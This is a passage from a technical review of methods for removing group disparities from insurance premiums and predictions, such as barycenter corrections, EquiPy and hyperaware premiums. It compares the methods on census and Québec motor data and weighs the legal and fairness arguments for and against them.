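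A model can meet one standard perfectly and still do badly on the other. Suppose half of the women have a predicted probability of 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of the men have 0.1 and half 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, half of each group gets a "yes", so the averages are equal, but the unfairness score is 0.15. Hu and colleagues do not state which of Fairlearn's limits they used.

The choice of measure cannot be the full explanation, because Fairlearn reached an unfairness score of 0.021 with one attribute. With two attributes, its score is close to what would remain if it had corrected only one of them. The second attribute accounts for 0.354 − 0.170 = 0.184 of the original unfairness, and adding the 0.021 left from the first gives 0.205. Hu and colleagues do not break the score down by attribute, so this could be a coincidence.

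The barycenter correction is faster because it only sorts the predictions of a model that the user has already trained. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models under the fairness limits and then picks one of them at random for each prediction.

Moriah and colleagues also tried exponentiated gradient on insurance premiums, where its limitations were more serious. The available version for continuous predictions could only equalize the average error across groups, and in their test the dependence between premium and gender rose from 29% to 32%. Fairlearn is therefore hardly a competitor for premiums, and beating it on yes-or-no tasks is weak evidence of how the barycenter correction would compare with methods made for pricing.

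On three smaller data sets, Hu and colleagues added FairBalance, which changes the training data, to the comparison. The results were less one-sided. On bank data with four attributes, the sequential correction and Fairlearn both reached an unfairness of 0.03. The sequential correction had an F1 score of 0.90, and Fairlearn had 0.91.

The third data set has ten sensitive attributes and only 4,464 records. The sequential correction left an unfairness score of 1.05, compared with 1.59 for Fairlearn and 3.77 for FairBalance. The score is a sum over the ten attributes, so the average is about 0.1 per attribute, which is still about 20 times as high as in the two-attribute test on income above $50,000. The sequential correction was also less accurate than FairBalance, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.99. Hu and colleagues do not report the uncorrected score or name the attributes. If all ten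 are yes-or-no attributes, they form 1,024 combinations with an average of about four records each, too few to measure joint parity.

### Who gains at each step

Hu and colleagues used the census data to examine what happens between the steps of a sequential correction. In these data, men's median income was $17,000 higher than women's, and the racial minority's income was $10,000 lower than everyone else's. Minority women gain from both corrections but gain more from the race correction, so they would prefer to have it first. Other women lose from the race correction and gain from the gender correction, so they would object to a plan that starts with race.

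This matters if an insurer phases in the corrections over several years. Hu and colleagues propose making part of the gender correction at the same time as the race correction, in the proportion that keeps women's average prediction constant.

They also report that both orders gave the same final result, as their theorem claims. Some of the evidence comes from 10,000 artificial records in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to the outcome. This is close to the simple case in which the published formula does work, so the agreement is weak evidence that the order doesn't matter for data in general.

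### The EquiPy software

Fernandes Machado and colleagues released EquiPy, a free Python package that lets others apply the correction. It needs only predictions and sensitive attributes, so the base model can come from any software. The attributes must be discrete, so an insurer would have to divide age into bands. Holistic AI's Python library also includes a version for two groups, *holisticai.bias.mitigation.WassersteinBarycenter*.

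EquiPy breaks ties with random noise, as Chzhen and colleagues did, on a scale of 0.0001 by default. If 10% of a group pay exactly the same premium, as can happen in a tariff with rating classes, even this small noise spreads them at random over ten percentage points of rank, and their corrected prices can differ noticeably. The same customer could get a different price on a second request unless the insurer stores the random draws.

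The package's introductory code example shows that predictions can jump when groups are small. It takes the ranks from a sample of eight people, four in each group, so a single step in rank covers a quarter of the group. Correcting for origin alone moves one prediction from 0.79 to 0.752, and correcting for gender as well moves it to 0.361. The example only demonstrates the commands, but an insurer with few customers who share a particular combination of attributes would face a milder form of the same problem.

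Fernandes Machado and colleagues then used census data to predict log income:

| Stage | Unfairness by ethnicity | Unfairness by sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.437 | 0.347 | 0.783 |
| After correction for ethnicity | 0.047 | 0.338 | 0.384 |
| After correction for sex | 0.073 | 0.034 | 0.106 |

The two corrections removed 86% of the total unfairness. The first raised the squared error only from 0.544 to 0.552, but it left unfairness by sex almost unchanged. An insurer with data on only one attribute therefore cannot assume that correcting for it will reduce unfairness in another. Fernandes Machado and colleagues note that practitioners often have no data on ethnicity, and advise checking that a correction for sex does not worsen differences by ethnicity.

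These results come from a single split of the data and have no margins of error. The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the software's default measure once as an approximation of the average gap between distributions and once as the largest gap.

*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares barycenter algorithms on standard fairness data sets. It uses them to correct the data that a logistic regression learns from, rather than to correct premiums. Most of the algorithms improved fairness. Those that work directly on the data points tended to lose accuracy, while those based on neural networks kept it but left some unfairness. An insurer that corrects only its premiums doesn't need to choose among these algorithms, because the barycenter has an exact formula when the values being corrected are single numbers.

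### Customers, claims and use by insurers

All of these tests apply new predictions to people whose behavior is already on record, so they don't measure how changing an insurer's prices changes who buys its policies.

In the French data, when the random forest predicts a 20% chance of a claim for a young driver, the barycenter method would base the premium on 9.93% instead. If the 20% prediction is right, the insurer collects about half of what this driver costs, and the low price would attract more such drivers. Older drivers, whose premiums make up the difference, could move to a competitor that charges them less.

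Moriah and colleagues used the data that come closest to an insurer's business. On a test sample of 14,000 policyholders, their model predicted 360,884 euros in premiums against 359,584 euros in claims. But these customers had all bought their policies at the old prices. An insurer could test the new prices by quoting corrected premiums to a random share of applicants and comparing their purchases, cancellations and claims with those of the rest.

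## Arguments over whether the correction is fair

The main objection to the barycenter correction is that it charges people different premiums because of their group, which anti-discrimination rules usually forbid. In 2026, Charpentier and two co-authors tested a version that sets prices without using the customer's group, but on data from Québec it left more than 40% of the gap between groups. Critics also argue that equal premiums hide real differences in risk and make safer customers pay for riskier ones, and that the equality may hold only within one insurer's portfolio.

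### The case for correcting

Insurance data can carry past bias into new prices. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, mention uneven enforcement of traffic law. If the police stop one group more often, its members collect more violations for the same driving, and their premiums may be too high under a model that uses violations. Some differences in claims between groups are real but have historical causes, such as unequal wealth. An insurer with more detailed data can justify more of these differences statistically.

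Other variables stand in for a deleted attribute, so an insurer that wants to remove a difference between groups has to measure it, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Côté and colleagues call the result "corrective direct discrimination".

The argument for the correction is strongest where the data overstate a group's risk, since the correction can then bring premiums closer to true costs. Where a group actually has higher claims, the correction moves premiums away from costs, and the case for it rests on solidarity between groups. The barycenter formula removes the whole difference between groups in both situations because it cannot distinguish them.

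### The correction uses the sensitive attribute

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, argued that equal premium distributions and freedom from proxy discrimination are different aims. Their definition of proxy discrimination compares two portfolios with the same share of each group, the same mix of permitted characteristics and the same claims for every type of customer. In one portfolio, most of group A lives in a single postcode, while in the other, group A is spread evenly across postcodes. A pricing rule avoids proxy discrimination if each customer would pay the same price in both portfolios.

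A price can satisfy strong parity and still fail this test. In one of their examples, expected claims are $2X_1 - 3D$, where $X_1$ is a permitted characteristic and $D$ is the sensitive attribute, here a number. Another permitted characteristic, $X_2$, has no effect on claims. Both characteristics correlate with $D$, and the best prediction of claims from $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone is $X_1 - X_2$. This price is independent of $D$, so every group faces the same distribution of prices. But the price depends on $X_2$ only because $X_2$ helps to predict $D$.

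Lindholm and colleagues prefer a price that averages the base model's predictions over the groups with fixed weights:

$$m^{\text{fixed}}(x) = \sum_s p_s\, m(x,s).$$

In the earlier postcode example, with half of all customers in each group, the fixed-weight price is 500 in both postcodes, instead of 560 and 440. The insurer needs data on customers' groups to train the model, but not to quote a price.

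This matters in the European Union, where insurers may not use a customer's sex in pricing under a 2004 directive on equal treatment and the Court of Justice's Test-Achats judgment, on which the European Commission issued guidelines in 2012. Under the fixed-weight price, a man and a woman with the same permitted characteristics pay the same. Under the barycenter correction they can pay different amounts, like the two customers with a predicted cost of 400 who pay 360 and 460. An EU insurer that used this correction for sex would set individual premiums by sex, which seems hard to reconcile with the rule. Lindholm and colleagues write more cautiously that it becomes "ambiguous" whether such methods avoid discrimination. The legal obstacle also depends on the place and the attribute. Côté and colleagues list race in Texas, religion in California and credit score in Ontario as other sensitive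 attributes.

Another difficulty is that the correction depends on a customer's predicted cost but not on the reason for it. In an invented health portfolio from Lindholm and colleagues, a man's expected cost equals his age minus 10. A woman's equals her age, plus 20 between the ages of 20 and 40 to cover pregnancy. Women of 30 and 50 therefore both cost 50, and any correction that works only on predicted costs gives them the same discount. If the aim is to share the cost of pregnancy between the sexes, the discount makes no sense for the woman of 50. By contrast, the fixed-weight price with equal weights is 35 at age 30 and 45 at age 50, so the younger woman gets the larger reduction. The example uses a common distribution other than the barycenter, but the barycenter formula would also give both women the same discount.

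The fixed-weight price also has drawbacks. In the health example, its mean squared error was 217.7, compared with 153.0 for the parity correction and 197.2 for a model that ignored sex. It also lacked the balance property because its average price of 39.63 was below average claims of 41.25, so the insurer would have to raise all prices by about 4%. The fixed-weight price is also not designed to equalize the groups. When Lindholm and colleagues made age and sex strongly correlated, it produced a larger gap between women's and men's average premiums than either the base model or the model that ignored sex.

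### The hyperaware premium

Côté and colleagues reply by placing the rival approaches on one scale, from pricing by risk to equal prices across groups. They define five premiums and compare them on about 768,000 vehicles that a Québec insurer covered in 2016 and 2017. The claims are for damage in at-fault accidents and average about $190 a year. They treat the driver's credit score, divided into good and poor, as the sensitive attribute because credit scores correlate strongly with race, gender and income.

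The last column of the table gives the Wasserstein distance between the premiums of drivers with good credit and those of drivers with poor credit. A distance of zero would mean strong parity.

| Premium | How the insurer calculates it | Uses the customer's group in the price | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Predicts claims from all characteristics, including the group | Yes | 116.9 |
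| Unaware | Predicts claims from permitted characteristics only | No | 62.7 |
| Aware | Averages the best-estimate premiums over the groups with fixed weights | No | 49.9 |
| Corrective | Moves the best-estimate premiums to the barycenter | Yes | 0.9 |
| Hyperaware | Predicts the corrective premium from permitted characteristics only | No | 49.8 |

The aware premium is Lindholm and colleagues' fixed-weight price, and the corrective premium is the barycenter correction, which Côté and colleagues calculated with EquiPy. The hyperaware premium is their attempt to keep the benefits of the barycenter without direct discrimination. The insurer first calculates corrective premiums for customers whose group it knows. It then trains another model to predict those premiums from permitted characteristics, and uses this model to quote prices. In symbols,

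$$m^{H}(x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, m^{\star}(x,s).$$

This averaging can undo much of the correction. Suppose that all customers in the example portfolio with the same base premium also have the same permitted characteristics. Of the customers with a base premium of 400, 60% belong to A and 40% to B. Their hyperaware premium is 0.6 × 360 + 0.4 × 460 = 400, the same as their base premium. Over the whole portfolio, the gap between the two groups' average premiums falls from 200 to about 127, whereas the full correction removes it.

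In the Québec data, the hyperaware premium reduced the distance between the groups no further than the aware premium, which does not aim at parity. These measurements by Côté and colleagues contradict their summary of the five premiums, which lists the hyperaware one as free of demographic disparities.

Within types of driver, the average hyperaware premium was close to the average corrective premium. Among drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance, 82% of whom had poor credit, the average premium was $538 under the best estimate, $468 under the aware premium, $429 under the hyperaware premium and $427 under the corrective premium. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the hyperaware model is trained to predict the average corrective premium for each type of driver. The corrective premium closes the rest of the gap between drivers with good and poor credit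 by charging them different prices for the same characteristics, which the hyperaware premium cannot do.

The hyperaware premium also depends on proxies, since the weights $P(s \mid x)$ amount to a guess at the customer's group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved for two groups that a different premium, the most accurate one that achieves full parity without using the attribute, also relies on an estimate of the customer's group. That premium can therefore charge people for characteristics that have nothing to do with their claims, and it can reverse the order of two customers in the same group. An insurer that removes the attribute from the formula may bring back proxy discrimination, this time in favor of the disadvantaged group.

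If the law forbids the direct use of an attribute and the aim is only to stop other variables from acting as proxies for it, the aware premium is the better choice. This aim matters in the Québec data, where the unaware premium for the inexperienced drivers without property insurance was typically $70 higher than the aware one, a difference equal to 13% of their average claims. The proxy effect also lowered some drivers' premiums, but by an average of at most $23 in any segment.

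### Differences in real risk

Strong parity also removes differences that most people would accept, such as a higher premium for driving more. Conditional demographic parity is narrower and requires equal distributions only among people who share certain legitimate characteristics, such as yearly mileage.

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending in which the two requirements conflict. A bank approves 50% of men and 50% of women overall, so ordinary parity holds. But it approves women less often than men at every income level: 60% of women and 80% of men with high incomes, 40% and 60% with medium incomes, and 20% and 40% with low incomes. The overall rates match only because the women who apply have higher incomes.

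An insurer could achieve conditional parity by applying the barycenter correction separately within each mileage band, but if there are many bands, each may contain too few customers. Ghassemi and colleagues avoid splitting the data by adding a penalty for conditional disparity while training the model. Their method doesn't need the sensitive attribute when predicting, but it isn't a post-processing method.

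Choosing the legitimate characteristics is harder, and Ghassemi and colleagues leave that choice to the user. If every permitted variable counts as legitimate, any price that leaves out the sensitive attribute satisfies conditional parity, including one that uses postcode as a proxy for race. Even a variable that measures risk directly can be disputed. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of night-time driving, which may differ by race because of past limits on where people could work and live. They do not consider parity a reasonable requirement for insurance portfolios, but because of cases like this they still recommend monitoring the differences between groups.

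Multicalibration, which Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin studied for non-life insurance in 2026, ties premiums to claims instead. In its basic form, it requires that the customers in each group who pay a given premium have average claims equal to that premium. The barycenter correction breaks this rule. In the example portfolio, customers who pay 360 after the correction have expected claims of 400 in group A and 300 in group B.

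No premium can satisfy both multicalibration and strong parity unless the groups have equal average claims. Under multicalibration, each group's average premium equals its average claims, while under strong parity all groups have the same average premium. The fixed-weight price can also fail multicalibration. In the postcode example, everyone pays 500, but members of A cost 600 and members of B cost 400. A regulator who wants premiums to match claims in every group may therefore have to let insurers use the sensitive attribute openly.

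### Cross-subsidies and departing customers

When groups have different expected claims, parity makes one group pay part of the other's costs, as B does for A in the example portfolio. Côté and colleagues call the change for each customer the parity cost. It averaged a $111 reduction for the inexperienced Québec drivers without property insurance and a $31 increase for drivers with at least 30 years' experience, property insurance and new-value cover.

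Drivers with good credit may already be subsidizing those with poor credit. Côté and colleagues also examined a modified version of the insurer's actual prices. Claims took up 87% of the premiums from drivers with good credit and 102% of those from drivers with poor credit. Because of the modifications, these figures do not show whether the insurer's real prices were fair.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, studied the effects of moving prices away from risk in an invented motor portfolio. They did not test the barycenter method. Their portfolio has eight risk levels, with prices from 88 to 116, and three protected groups whose average risk prices are 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. Merging neighboring levels into larger price classes makes a customer's class less informative about their group but makes prices less accurate. With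 only two classes, the typical difference between a customer's price and their risk is about 4.4. The lowest-risk group pays 1.07 too much on average and the highest-risk group 1.12 too little.

The insurer can try to repair this with surcharges on some classes and rebates on others. With four classes, such transfers can bring every group's average premium back to its average risk, and the mean squared difference between price and risk rises only from 3.97 to 4.20. With two classes, no set of transfers can achieve this. Hansen and colleagues look for prices at which no group subsidizes another, while strong parity requires a subsidy whenever average risks differ. Their analysis supports treating the choice as a trade-off between several goals, with no single measure of fairness.

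A partial correction is one way to make that trade-off. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, members of B pay 60 more than their expected claims instead of 120. A partial correction also limits the insurer's losses if customers leave. In the extreme case, where every member of B moves to a competitor that charges by risk, the insurer keeps only members of A. After a full correction, they pay 520 and cost 600, so the insurer loses 80 per policy. After a half correction, it loses 40. A rule that binds all insurers would remove the cheaper competitor, although customers could still buy less cover. Neither Hansen and colleagues nor Côté and colleagues model these reactions, so it remains unclear how many customers would leave.

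Côté and colleagues suggest that public money could replace the cross-subsidy. The disadvantaged group would pay the corrective premium, everyone else would pay the best-estimate premium, and the state would reimburse insurers for the difference. In the example portfolio, this would cost the state 48 per policy. Group A would pay 520 on average and group B would pay 400, which would reduce the gap from 200 to 120 but not achieve parity.

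### The insurer's portfolio and the market

An insurer has data only on its own customers, who are not a random sample of the population. Parity within each company therefore does not guarantee parity across the market. Suppose two insurers have the same number of customers, and one charges everyone 300 while the other charges everyone 500. Women make up 80% of customers at the cheaper company and 20% at the other. Both companies satisfy strong parity, yet women pay 340 on average and men pay 460.

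Côté, Côté and Charpentier studied this problem in a 2024 preprint on selection bias, stating in the title that portfolio-specific fairness "fails to extend market-wide". Hansen and colleagues cite another paper by the same three researchers, *Recoverability of market-wide fair insurance premiums under selection bias* (2026), on how the difference between portfolio and population affects fairness corrections.

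If each insurer bases its correction on its own portfolio, different insurers will also treat the same characteristics differently. Lindholm and colleagues doubt that customers would understand this or that regulators could supervise it. They suggest that insurers could base the correction on the whole market instead, though they discuss this for methods that adjust a model's inputs.

However, weights taken from the market break the balance property if the insurer's own mix of customers differs. With equal weights for A and B in the example portfolio, the average premium would be 500, while expected claims are 520. Hansen and colleagues found a related conflict in their motor example. When they changed the reference population from equal groups to shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, transfers that balanced over that population could no longer make every group's average premium equal its average risk.

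Charpentier has also questioned the mathematical approach. In *Melting contestation* (2023), he and Laurence Barry, a researcher on insurance and big data, argued that measures of bias may not be enough to make insurance fair, because they take the protected groups as given. Groups gain protection through public debate and protest, which become less likely when each person gets an individual price and cannot easily see that others are in the same position. An insurer could remove every price gap by gender and race and still treat a group unfairly because nobody has thought to measure it.
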